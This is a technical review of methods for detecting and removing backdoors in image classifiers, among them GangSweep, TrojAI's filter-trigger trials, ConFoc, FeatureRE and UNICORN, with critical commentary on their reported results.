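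To repair the model, they stamped the masks on validation images, kept the correct labels and retrained for three passes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's success rate fell below 1% with one, two or four squares and with the randomly placed one. When they also flipped randomly selected images, which moves the square to the other side, the success rate was 0.6% after retraining with GangSweep's masks and 74.9% after retraining with Neural Cleanse's.

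Across the five main networks, the success rate after repair ranged from 0.15% to 9.6%. The two highest rates were in a face recogniser with a Trojan Attack backdoor (5.6%) and the ImageNet network (9.6%), whose attacker had hidden the trigger so that the poisoned images looked normal and had correct labels.

The accuracy figures are harder to accept. The repaired CIFAR-10 network classified 91.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.5% before the repair and 83.5% for a network that never had a backdoor. Three passes through a small set of images should hardly add nine points to a properly trained network. Qiao and colleagues started from a network of the same type with 95.0% accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues' network was probably undertrained. The face and ImageNet networks also improved, but Zhu and colleagues retrained these on the entire validation set and don't say whether they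 measured accuracy on other images.

GangSweep took 913 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. On the face recogniser VGG-Face, which has 2,622 classes and much larger images, GangSweep was 8.3 times faster than Neural Cleanse. Zhu and colleagues say that GangSweep also detected the backdoor in VGG-Face, but their chart of anomaly indices omits that model.

### Does the generator stay near real images?

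Zhu and colleagues attribute GangSweep's success to the "reconstructive power" of GANs. But GangSweep, like DeepInspect, uses the fixed classifier in place of a discriminator trained on real photographs.

They claim that the generator nevertheless keeps its masks close to the data manifold, the small region of pixel space where real images lie. It compresses each image to a short code before producing the mask, which should rule out random noise. As evidence, they compare its masks with the output of three standard methods for computing adversarial perturbations, using a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger is a 3×3 white square. Given two pictures of cars, the standard methods returned a different pattern of noise for each, while the generator returned the square both times.

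This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because the methods also differ in how many pictures they use at once. The standard methods treat each picture separately, so nothing pushes them to return the same pattern twice, while the generator learns from many pictures together. Neural Cleanse also learns from many pictures together, and it largely recovered a single square in the paper's experiments without a generator.

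The standard methods also had to keep the L2 norm of the change below 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit ruled out the trigger, because painting a 3×3 white square on a mid-grey background changes 27 values by 0.5 each, which gives a norm of √6.75, or about 2.6.

A convincing test would train the same generator with and without a discriminator in its loss and compare the masks, or optimise a single mask over all images under the same size penalty. Zhu and colleagues did neither, but their experiments do support the claim that a generator trained on many images often finds a planted patch.

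### A rerun in 2025

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran GangSweep and updated versions of Neural Cleanse and MESA to compare them with a method of their own. They used MNIST, German traffic signs and a version of PubFig with the faces of 83 celebrities. The first number in each table cell is the share of target classes that the method found, and the second is the share of images that its reconstructed trigger caused the network to misclassify.

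| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequered square, MNIST | 99% / 99% | 99% / 81% | 38% / 62% |
| Two triggers with different targets, MNIST | 78% / 99% | 89% / 69% | 88% / 13% |
| Stripes over the whole image, MNIST | 78% / 6% | 11% / 30% | 50% / 17% |
| Chequered square, GTSRB | 80% / 91% | 70% / 71% | 19% / 88% |
| Stripes over the whole image, GTSRB | 81% / 81% | 10% / 8% | 19% / 74% |
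| Coloured square over facial features, PubFig | 56% / 97% | 95% / 99% | 50% / 75% |
| Smile, PubFig | 62% / 83% | 72% / 99% | 60% / 83% |

The results for stripes on traffic signs confirm GangSweep's advantage on triggers that cover the whole image. On MNIST it did much worse than one would expect from the 78%. It judged only 53% of all classes correctly, so it must have flagged many clean ones, and its reconstructed stripes hardly worked. GangSweep also found fewer targets than the other two methods when a model had two triggers. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the two triggers had different target classes, so each search had only one trigger to find.

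MESA did worst overall. It needs to know the trigger's size, which could explain its results on the stripes, but not why it found only 19% of the targets for a small square on traffic signs. It was also the slowest, taking 3,321 seconds per PubFig image, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse and 57 for GangSweep.

On faces, GangSweep's masks worked on most images but looked little like the trigger. When the trigger was a coloured square, they differed from it by an average of 0.56 per pixel, compared with 0.15 for Neural Cleanse's masks. Sun and colleagues found that all three methods tended to draw the target person's facial features instead of the trigger. A network trained to recognise Hugh Jackman responds to his face at least as readily as to a coloured square, so a search for whatever produces his name can find either. Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength that the generator's output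 is close to real images, but this would make the mistake more likely.

Sun and colleagues also note that when the defender knows the target class, even retraining with random images as "triggers" brings the attack success rate below 30%. Much of the improvement after a repair may therefore depend little on how well the trigger was reconstructed. Zhu and colleagues report no such control, but the comparison between MESA and a single patch shows that the choice of trigger can matter.

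Isolate Trigger pushes each image away from its true class and records which class the network then assigns it, so it doesn't need a separate search for every class. It then compares the suspect network with a clean one, trained on the defender's own data, to mask out ordinary features such as eyes and mouths. In the same seven tests, it found between 83% and 99% of the target classes. These numbers come from its inventors, who also chose the attacks. It still had difficulty with the stripes. Its reconstructions of them differed from the real ones by 0.23 per pixel on MNIST and 0.29 on traffic signs, compared with at most 0.07 for the other triggers with a fixed pattern.

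## Testing and repairing models with restyled images: the TrojAI filter trials and ConFoc

DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep have trouble with a trigger that recolours the whole image. A simpler way to look for one is to apply an ordinary photo filter to clean images and check whether the classifier's predictions change. Zhang and colleagues built a detector on this idea for TrojAI, whose organisers had planted filter triggers in hundreds of networks. Restyled images can also help repair a network. In *ConFoc*, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020) retrain a suspect network on pictures with the same content in many styles, without looking for the trigger.

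### The TrojAI test models

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own set of trained networks, about half of which had backdoors. NIST, the US standards institute, published part of each set for the competing teams to practise on and kept the rest hidden. The December 2020 round, for instance, had 1,008 public image classifiers and 576 hidden ones. Over the whole programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, including language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

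The teams sent NIST a packaged program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models using a machine without internet access, so the teams never received the models. Reese and colleagues explain that this stopped people from solving the problem by hand, since the aim was automatic detection.

In the early rounds, each picture showed an invented traffic sign in front of a street photograph. Polygon triggers were single-colour patches with up to 12 sides. Some worked only at a certain place in the image and others only in a certain colour, so a red polygon might activate the backdoor when a blue one did not. The evaluators then extended colour-dependent triggers from a patch to the whole picture and called these Instagram triggers, after the photo-sharing app.

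In the December 2020 round, half of the backdoored models had polygon triggers and half had filter triggers. Of the five filters, Gotham turns the picture black and white, Nashville gives it pale pinkish colours, Kelvin oversaturates it with a strong sepia effect, and Lomo imitates a Russian film camera. Zhang and colleagues describe the fifth, Toaster, only as "Date Night".

### How TrojAI scored detectors

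For each model, a detector returned a probability $p$ that it had a backdoor. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average over all models of

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.69, and lower is better. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the model is clean, an answer of 0.9 costs 2.3 and an answer of 0.999 costs 6.9, although a user would reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and learned to cut off extreme values. In the August 2020 round, one detector from Indiana University had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 0.5 throughout, even though it ranked the models better than chance.

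The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Indiana detector had an AUC of 0.71. AUC is fairer to badly calibrated detectors, but a user checking a single downloaded model still needs a cutoff, and AUC does not help them choose one.

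### Trying five known filters

The detector by Zhang and colleagues only queries the model, and it looks for polygon triggers first. They had found that a polygon's exact shape hardly matters, so the detector stamps squares of several sizes and random colours on clean images. A single random colour exposed about 54% of the polygon backdoors. The detector tries filters only if this stage finds nothing. The order matters because some networks with a filter trigger also responded to a polygon, while those with a polygon trigger did not respond to filters.

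The filter stage needs clean images of every class, and TrojAI supplied 10 or 20 per class. The detector applies each of the five filters to each image and queries the network. If the network confidently assigns the filtered image to a different class from the unfiltered one, the detector adds one to a counter for the original class. Once any class's counter reaches a set limit, the detector reports a probable backdoor. Otherwise, it reports that the model is probably clean.

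Zhang and colleagues describe this as a search over every pair of source and target classes. Each query shows which class the image has moved to, so covering all 600 pairs among 25 classes requires no extra queries. With 20 images per class and five filters, the search takes 25 × 20 × 5 = 2,500 queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of classes, so a network with 1,000 classes would need 100,000. Reconstructing a trigger separately for each pair in that network, as Neural Cleanse proposes for triggers with one source class, would take 999,000 searches.

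The published algorithm is looser than this description because it counts every changed prediction, regardless of the filter or the new class. Ten stop signs classified into ten different new classes therefore count as much as ten all classified as speed-limit signs, although only the second result points to a backdoor. Counting only the changes to the most common new class for each filter would be stricter and would need no more queries.

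On 75 models with filter triggers and 75 clean ones, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.95 for a similar test with polygons. They also ran both stages on 288 other TrojAI models and compared the results with ABS, a detector that needs the model's weights:

| Detector | Access | AUC | Cross-entropy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon and filter search | Queries only | 0.903 | 0.318 ± 0.075 |
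| ABS | Weights | 0.910 | 0.355 ± 0.072 |

They conclude that their method is better because its cross-entropy is lower, but the two intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show which detector is better. Matching ABS without access to the weights is still a good result. The two stages together took about 22 minutes per model, but these networks had between 5 and 25 classes, so the timing gives little idea of how long a large classifier would take.

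Most of the errors were false alarms. Filters also change the predictions of clean networks, because a black-and-white filter, for example, removes colour that may be the main difference between two signs. The detector relies on filters changing a backdoored network's predictions for most images of a class and a clean network's for only a few, but some clean networks responded almost exactly like backdoored ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these networks had acquired a backdoor by accident in ordinary training. If so, someone could exploit it as well as a planted one.

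A more basic limitation is that the search only tries filters on its list. In these experiments, the list contained exactly the five filters the evaluators had used. An attacker who writes a new filter, or uses a texture such as the elephant skin in the experiments by Casper and colleagues, would escape detection unless the network also responded to one of the five. Zhang and colleagues could have measured how often unlisted filters escape detection by leaving one off the list and testing models with that trigger, but they report no such test.

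A longer list of filters would help, but each added filter also raises the chance of a false alarm on a clean network. If each filter caused a false alarm in 2% of clean networks, independently of the others, five filters would cause at least one false alarm in about 10% of clean networks, and fifty filters would do so in about 64%.

### Detecting filter triggers without a list

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) can search for a filter trigger without being given the attacker's filter in a list of candidates. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time, looking for one that increases the score of the same output class whatever the image shows. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger to confirm that the model has a backdoor. For filter triggers, it treats the filter as a transformation and learns its parameters.

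The simplest transformation of this kind replaces the colour $c$ of each pixel, a list of its red, green and blue values, with

$$c' = A\,c + b$$

where $A$ is a table of nine numbers and $b$ a list of three. A sepia filter has roughly the rows (0.39, 0.77, 0.19), (0.35, 0.69, 0.17) and (0.27, 0.53, 0.13) in $A$, and zeros in $b$. It turns a bluish pixel of (0.20, 0.40, 0.60) into a brownish one of (0.50, 0.45, 0.34). A search over these 12 numbers covers many colour filters that nobody has named. It can't produce a texture, because each new pixel would then have to depend on its neighbours as well.

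Zhang and colleagues point out that stimulating neurons one by one becomes less reliable in layers with many neurons, because the size of each step needs careful tuning. They doubt that ABS performs well on large networks such as DenseNet-121.

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) look for backdoors using only the weights of the last layer, without modelling the trigger. This layer has one row of weights for each class. Training normally raises the weights in a row for features found in images of that class and lowers them for features of other classes. Images with a patch trigger, however, keep most of the features of their original class but carry the target class's label. Training on them therefore raises the weights in the target's row for features of every class, and the row's average weight tends to be unusually high.

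To test for this, they sort the average weights of the rows and compute

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

If the averages for five classes are −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.05, $Q$ is 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. A high $Q$ suggests that the top class is the target of a backdoor.

This takes almost no computation and no images. Fields and colleagues tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI's second round. A lower threshold for $Q$ catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models:

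| Trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of about 9%, the method misses 1.0% of polygon backdoors and 16.3% of filter backdoors. The paper's text instead gives a 2% miss rate for filters at the same false-alarm rate. The 2% figure is inconsistent with the rest of the table, because it would mean that a looser threshold misses more backdoors than a strict one.

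Fields and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way filters alter every feature of a picture, and alter each picture differently. The signature they look for depends on triggered images keeping the features of their original class, and a filter leaves fewer of these intact than a small polygon does. The share of training data the attacker had poisoned also correlated more strongly with $Q$ for filters (0.51) than for polygons (0.27), so weakly poisoned models with filter triggers are probably the hardest to catch.

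### What TrojAI concluded about detection and removal

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the programme. Over five image-classification rounds between 2020 and 2022, the best inversion-based detectors they list had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93. The lowest AUC came in the last round, so detecting backdoors in image classifiers was still an unsolved problem when the programme moved on to other kinds of model.

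Part of this success came from making the search faster. K-Arm, from Purdue University, switches between classes during the search instead of finishing one before starting the next. At each step it picks a class whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, with some randomness to avoid dropping a class too early. In one TrojAI model, the true target class had a larger trigger than many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

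According to the final report, inversion has difficulty with filters and also relies on a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space, so attackers can design backdoors to evade it. One team member's attack, GRASP, changes how the network behaves near triggered images so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. A search through known filters uses no gradients, so GRASP should not hide a backdoor from it. The two kinds of search can miss different backdoors, which is a reason to run both.

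From 2022, TrojAI also studied mitigation, meaning the removal of a backdoor or the suppression of its effect. The evaluators scored this with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy is measured on clean images. If a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 98% to 96%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

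In the 2024 round on repairing image classifiers, simply pruning weights had a fidelity of 0.52, while a method from the research institute SRI reached at least 0.94. SRI's method uses a second network that compares each incoming image's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects the activations if they look suspicious. To train that network, SRI needed 288 classifiers already known to be clean or backdoored. The backdoored half had patch triggers, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method handles filter triggers.

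Another TrojAI team, from the company Peraton, used altered images to screen inputs in a running system. Its method varies clean images in many ways and records how the network's outputs change. It then rejects an incoming image if varying that image changes the outputs differently. Reese and colleagues note that this works better if the defender assumes a type of trigger in advance, such as a filter rather than a polygon.

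They conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Repair can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left. If the model had no backdoor, repair loses some accuracy without any benefit.

### ConFoc: retraining on the same content in many styles

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava published ConFoc before most of these rounds. They assume that a network learns both content and style, including those of the trigger. If the network is trained on the same sign as a photograph, as a drawing and in the colours of several paintings, always with the correct label, only the content reliably predicts that label. A network that relies on content should be harder to mislead.

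The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, which they call the healing set.
2. For each image, use style transfer to make a version with only its content and up to eight more in the styles of other pictures.
3. Retrain the suspect network on the originals and all the new versions.

ConFoc makes these images much as Gatys and colleagues do, but leaves out the style loss for the content version. After the repair, the user can classify ordinary images as usual or restyle each incoming image first.

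ConFoc can be used on any suspect model without knowing the trigger, the target class or whether the network has a backdoor. It did no harm to a clean traffic-sign network, whose accuracy rose slightly from 97.9% to 98.4%. However, it gives the owner no information about the attack.

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava tested the method on a traffic-sign network with a white square as the trigger, and on face recognisers with the square and watermark triggers from the Trojan Attack. They limited the face task to 40 people the network recognised well. The healing sets ranged from 3.3% (roughly 1,200 images) to 10% of the training data for signs, and from 1.67% to 5% for faces.

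The table shows the results with the smallest healing sets. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of triggered images that the network classified correctly.

| Backdoor | Before repair | ConFoc | Retraining on clean images only | Neural Cleanse unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, signs | 93.8% / 8.4% | 0.0% / 96.1% | 0.0% / 96.1% | 3.3% / 58.8% |
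| Square, faces | 99.7% / 2.7% | 0.7% / 96.1% | 0.2% / 82.9% | 0.0% / 96.1% |
| Watermark, faces | 81.2% / 18.6% | 0.1% / 91.2% | 9.1% / 83.7% | 1.3% / 89.6% |

ConFoc reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all three networks. The rate also fell below 1% with the larger healing sets and against harder patch triggers on signs, such as a bigger square, random pixels, and four marks with different target classes.

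The second number matters because an attacker may be satisfied with any wrong answer. With a 10% healing set, Neural Cleanse unlearning reduced the attack's success rate on signs from 93.8% to zero, but the network still misclassified about a third of the triggered signs. Since accuracy on clean images had not fallen, TrojAI's fidelity formula would give this repair a perfect score of 1. TrojAI's leaderboard listed accuracy on triggered images separately but did not rank methods by it.

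The comparison is less favourable to restyling than it first appears. Retraining on the original healing images alone also removed the white-square backdoor completely, so adding restyled images made no difference. Restyled images helped with the two face backdoors, mostly by improving accuracy on triggered images. In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, retraining on clean images had left similar backdoors almost intact. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava retrained for several passes and kept the best network, whereas the Neural Cleanse recipe uses a single pass. They suggest that one pass was too few to remove the white-square backdoor in their Neural Cleanse test, even though they supplied the attacker's actual trigger.

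ConFoc also varied the number of styles and reported the best repaired network for each backdoor and healing set. If that choice depended partly on the attack success rate, a defender could not make it the same way, because measuring that rate requires the trigger. The paper's charts suggest that four styles are enough in practice.

### When the trigger is itself a style

All the triggers in these experiments were patches or watermarks. A white square has a shape and a position, so in style-transfer terms it is mainly content, and a network that ignores style could still respond to it. ConFoc probably removes the trigger simply because the network gradually forgets it while training on many correctly labelled images without it. Restyled copies provide more such images. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also mention this forgetting effect.

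A sepia trigger would better test whether the network learns to ignore style. If one of the defender's style pictures resembles the trigger, the healing set will contain sepia images with correct labels. Retraining on them is much like unlearning with the attacker's own trigger, and should work well. Otherwise, success depends on whether learning to ignore eight styles teaches the network to ignore a ninth. It is encouraging that the repaired networks were about as accurate on two unfamiliar styles as on a familiar one, but nobody had trained those networks to treat either unfamiliar style as a trigger.

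In the closest experiment, an attacker who knows about ConFoc stamps the white square on training images, then restyles them with one of the pictures that the defender will use. ConFoc lowered this attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava regard the shared style as the best case for the attacker, but with a pure style trigger it would be best for the defender, since the healing images would show the same style with the right labels.

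Their threat model also excludes attackers who edit a picture after it is taken. This rules out most photo filters, although a tinted lens or coloured lighting could have a similar effect on the original photograph.

The optional step of restyling incoming images may be more useful against a style trigger than against a patch. When Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava restyled test images without repairing the network first, the patch attacks still worked because the patch survived the restyling. If the trigger is a sepia tint, redrawing the photograph in other colours would replace much of it. Restyling takes about 3 seconds per image with gradient descent, or 0.015 seconds with a network trained in advance for one style. Since style transfer never separates content from style completely, some of the tint could remain and might still activate a strongly trained backdoor.

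## FeatureRE and UNICORN: reconstructing triggers that change the whole image

ConFoc can weaken a backdoor but doesn't reveal its trigger, and the filter search by Zhang and colleagues only tries filters on its list. To reconstruct an unknown style trigger, a defender needs a search that can produce style changes not listed in advance. FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BEAGLE all learn a transformation that takes the image as input, as GangSweep's generator does. But a transformation flexible enough to imitate any style can also make a clean network output any class, so each method needs another constraint to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones.

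### What a mask and a pattern cannot express

In the Neural Cleanse formula, a pixel value $x$ becomes $(1-m)x + m\Delta$. Because $m$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula can't increase the difference between two values of $x$ at the same position in different images. Many photo filters increase contrast. If a filter darkens shadows from 0.2 to 0.05 and brightens highlights from 0.8 to 0.95, the difference grows from 0.6 to 0.9, which would require $m = -0.5$.

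The formula also treats the red, green and blue channels separately. Two images might have pixels at the same position that both have a red value of 0.5 and differ only in green, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. A black-and-white filter computes one brightness from all three channels, so it gives the second pixel a higher red value than the first. The formula gives both pixels the same red value, whatever the mask and pattern are.

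Research on triggers that use a neural network to restyle the whole picture showed that detectors of the time mostly missed them. Even for ordinary filters, a search works well only if its formula suits the trigger. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse and ABS on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks. ABS has one setting for patches and another that models a filter as a linear transformation. The table shows the share of networks that each search classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

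| Search | Polygon patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Slight warping (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 90% | 60% | 55% |

Cheng and colleagues explain that the Nashville filter simply changes the values in a channel, which a linear formula can represent. The same formula does little better than guessing on the Toaster filter.

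A neural network could represent all of these filters. Limiting the size of its changes keeps it from simply drawing the target class but still allows adversarial perturbations. Because the network receives the image as input, it can compute a separate perturbation for each image, which is easier than finding one that works on all of them. This more flexible search is therefore more likely to produce false triggers than a search for a fixed pattern.

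### FeatureRE: triggered images share a few activations

Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, presented FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* in 2022. A trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so they infer that the activations responsible for the backdoor must be largely independent of those that represent the picture's content.

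To check this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including a patch, a photo filter and warping. In the last convolutional layer, they picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the backdoor and plotted how strongly each image activated them. Most triggered images activated these neurons to a similar degree, but varied widely in the features that distinguish clean images from one another. The plots show only the neurons' overall activation, so they support the idea but don't prove that each neuron takes a fixed value.

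Wang, Mei and colleagues describe the region where triggered images lie as a hyperplane in feature space:

$$H = \{\,a : m \odot a = m \odot t\,\}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, the mask $m$ selects some of the neurons, $t$ holds the values those neurons take, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a layer has five neurons and the mask selects the fourth. Two triggered photographs might produce the activations (0.3, 1.2, 0.0, 5.0, 0.7) and (1.1, 0.2, 0.4, 5.0, 0.1), which share only the fourth value. If a clean photograph produces (0.9, 0.5, 1.3, 0.2, 0.6), replacing its fourth value with 5.0 should make the rest of the network output the target class.

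FeatureRE searches for the mask and an image transformation $F$ together. It cuts the classifier in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into activations, and the second part, $B$, turns activations into a class. For a suspected target class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; L\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot a + m \odot t\big),\; y_t\Big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m \odot A(F(x))\big)$$

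subject to

$$\lVert F(x) - x \rVert \le \tau_1, \qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m \odot A(F(x))\big) \le \tau_2, \qquad \lVert m \rVert \le \tau_3$$

In words, FeatureRE transforms the clean images, averages the activations that the mask selects, and inserts these averages into the activations of untransformed images. The loss is low if $B$ then outputs the target class. The transformation $F$ is a UNet, a neural network that turns one image into another of the same size. The search alternates between improving $F$ and improving $m$ for up to 400 rounds.

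### Which constraint stops false triggers

The first constraint keeps the transformed image close to the original. Its default limit is a mean squared error of 0.15, measured after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, this allows a typical pixel change of about 20 brightness levels out of 256. Cheng and colleagues change pixels by at most 16 levels when they generate adversarial images, so a false trigger can easily satisfy the first constraint.

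The second constraint, which limits how much the selected activations vary between transformed images, does more to prevent $F$ from computing separate adversarial noise for each picture. Such noise would probably activate different neurons each time, so the activations would vary too much. A planted trigger should activate the same neurons to about the same level.

The third constraint limits the mask to 5% of the layer. If the mask covered every neuron, the search would overwrite the activations with the same values for every image, and the output would no longer depend on the image. Any set of activations that produced the target class would then count as a trigger.

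A universal adversarial perturbation can still satisfy all three constraints because it may have much the same effect on every image. In an appendix, Wang, Mei and colleagues say they use a separate method from earlier work to distinguish these perturbations from planted triggers. They report no results without this method, so it is unclear how many false triggers they would find using the constraints alone.

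FeatureRE flags a class if inserting the shared activations makes the classifier assign more than 80% of images to that class. Because the test uses the inserted activations and not the transformed images, a positive result doesn't guarantee that applying the reconstructed transformation to an image will cause the same misclassification.

### How FeatureRE compares with earlier methods

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE and four earlier methods on CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each trigger. The defender had ten clean images per class. The table shows the share of networks that each method classified correctly.

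| Trigger | TABOR | DeepInspect | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 60% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 50% | 73% | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Separate trigger per image (input-aware) | 50% | 55% | 55% | 58% | 95% |

FeatureRE has no advantage on patches over methods that assume a small patch. But it found 18 of the 20 backdoors that used the filter, compared with 13 for ABS, six for DeepInspect, five for TABOR and none for K-Arm. DeepInspect's result supports the expectation that it would struggle with colour filters, because its generator never sees the image.

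The evidence on style triggers is narrow. All the filter backdoors in this comparison used Nashville, the filter that a simple linear formula can represent. Wang, Mei and colleagues mention generated style triggers as a reason for developing FeatureRE but did not test any.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. FeatureRE flagged one of the 20 clean networks in every row of the table. The other methods' false alarms hardly vary between rows either, so every row probably uses the same 20 networks. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 25%.

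Another experiment shows what happens when the search has more freedom. Using input-aware triggers, Wang, Mei and colleagues varied the limit on how far the transformation may change the image:

| Limit on image change ($\tau_1$) | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.15 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.35 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Loosening the limit hardly changes overall accuracy, but it shifts the errors from missed backdoors to false alarms. A style trigger that changes the image strongly may need the loosest limit, where false alarms are most common.

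Cutting the network at an earlier layer lowered the average accuracy from about 95% to 87%, probably because earlier layers mix the backdoor's features with ordinary ones. A search took about nine minutes on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on a 200-class version of ImageNet, even with K-Arm's method of choosing promising classes first.

FeatureRE can also use the mask to repair the network without retraining, by reversing the sign of every activation the mask selects. This lowered the success rate of the Nashville trigger from 99.0% to 0.3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 91.3%. The repair depends only on selecting the right neurons, so it can succeed even if the reconstructed transformation looks nothing like the attacker's filter.

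An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the network to mix the backdoor's activations with ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this with a patch trigger, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The network's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice.

### UNICORN: finding a space where the trigger is simple

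*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them to another representation of the image instead of its pixels. A trigger that is complicated as a change of pixels may be simple in that representation.

Suppose one describes each pixel by its brightness and two numbers for its tint. A sepia filter leaves the brightness roughly as it was and sets the two tint numbers to the same brown everywhere. In this description, a mask that covers the tint numbers and a pattern that holds the brown can reproduce the filter for every photograph. UNICORN writes the triggered image as

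$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \phi(x) + m \odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the image into the new description and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. For a patch trigger, $\phi$ can simply leave the image unchanged, and the formula becomes the one in Neural Cleanse.

The defender doesn't know which description suits the trigger, so UNICORN has to learn it. One UNet, $P$, stands in for $\phi$ and another, $Q$, for its inverse. The search adjusts both networks together with the mask and the pattern until the triggered images move into the suspected class. Four constraints limit it:

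| Constraint | Default limit | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $Q(P(x))$ must be close to $x$ | 0.01 | Changing the image even when the mask is empty |
| Small mask | 10% of the transformed image | Overwriting most of the picture |
| Similarity of original and triggered image | SSIM above 0.85, where 1 means identical | Destroying the visible content |
| Disentanglement | Loss below 0.5 | Triggers whose effect depends on the picture |

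The transformation is therefore only approximately invertible. If the limit of 0.01 refers to the average change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, even an error this small allows adversarial noise. The mask limit also makes the sepia example harder, because the tint numbers make up two thirds of that description. $P$ would have to produce a more compact description or use small mask values.

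Disentanglement is the constraint most relevant to false triggers. UNICORN searches for a mask $m'$ that covers about 10% of the activations in the last convolutional layer. It takes the activations inside this mask from a triggered image and the others from a different, clean image, then passes the mixture through the rest of the network. If the trigger belongs to a backdoor, the network should still output the target class. The limit of 0.5 on the loss corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target class.

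This is close to the splicing step in FeatureRE. To test the idea, Wang, Mei and colleagues combined the activations from a planted patch with those of 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.3% of the time.

### What UNICORN found

UNICORN's reconstructed triggers moved an average of 95.6% of test images into the target class across nine network architectures and eight kinds of trigger. The tests covered CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and the search used ten clean images per class. Reconstructions of the three photo-filter triggers (1977, Kelvin and Moon) worked about as well as those of the patch triggers.

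A flexible search might work as well on a clean network as on a backdoored one, so Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested detection on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each trigger. They flagged a network if the reconstructed trigger worked on more than 90% of images for any class. The table shows both measures for Neural Cleanse and UNICORN.

| Trigger | Success of reconstruction, Neural Cleanse | Success of reconstruction, UNICORN | Detection accuracy, Neural Cleanse | Detection accuracy, UNICORN |
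|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1977 filter | 63.6% | 96.5% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 61.9% | 99.95% | 67.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN found all 20 filter backdoors, while Neural Cleanse found two. Like FeatureRE, it raised one false alarm among 20 clean networks, so its false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. *UNICORN* doesn't compare the method with FeatureRE, and the two papers tested detection on different filters, so their results don't show which method is better at finding style triggers. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

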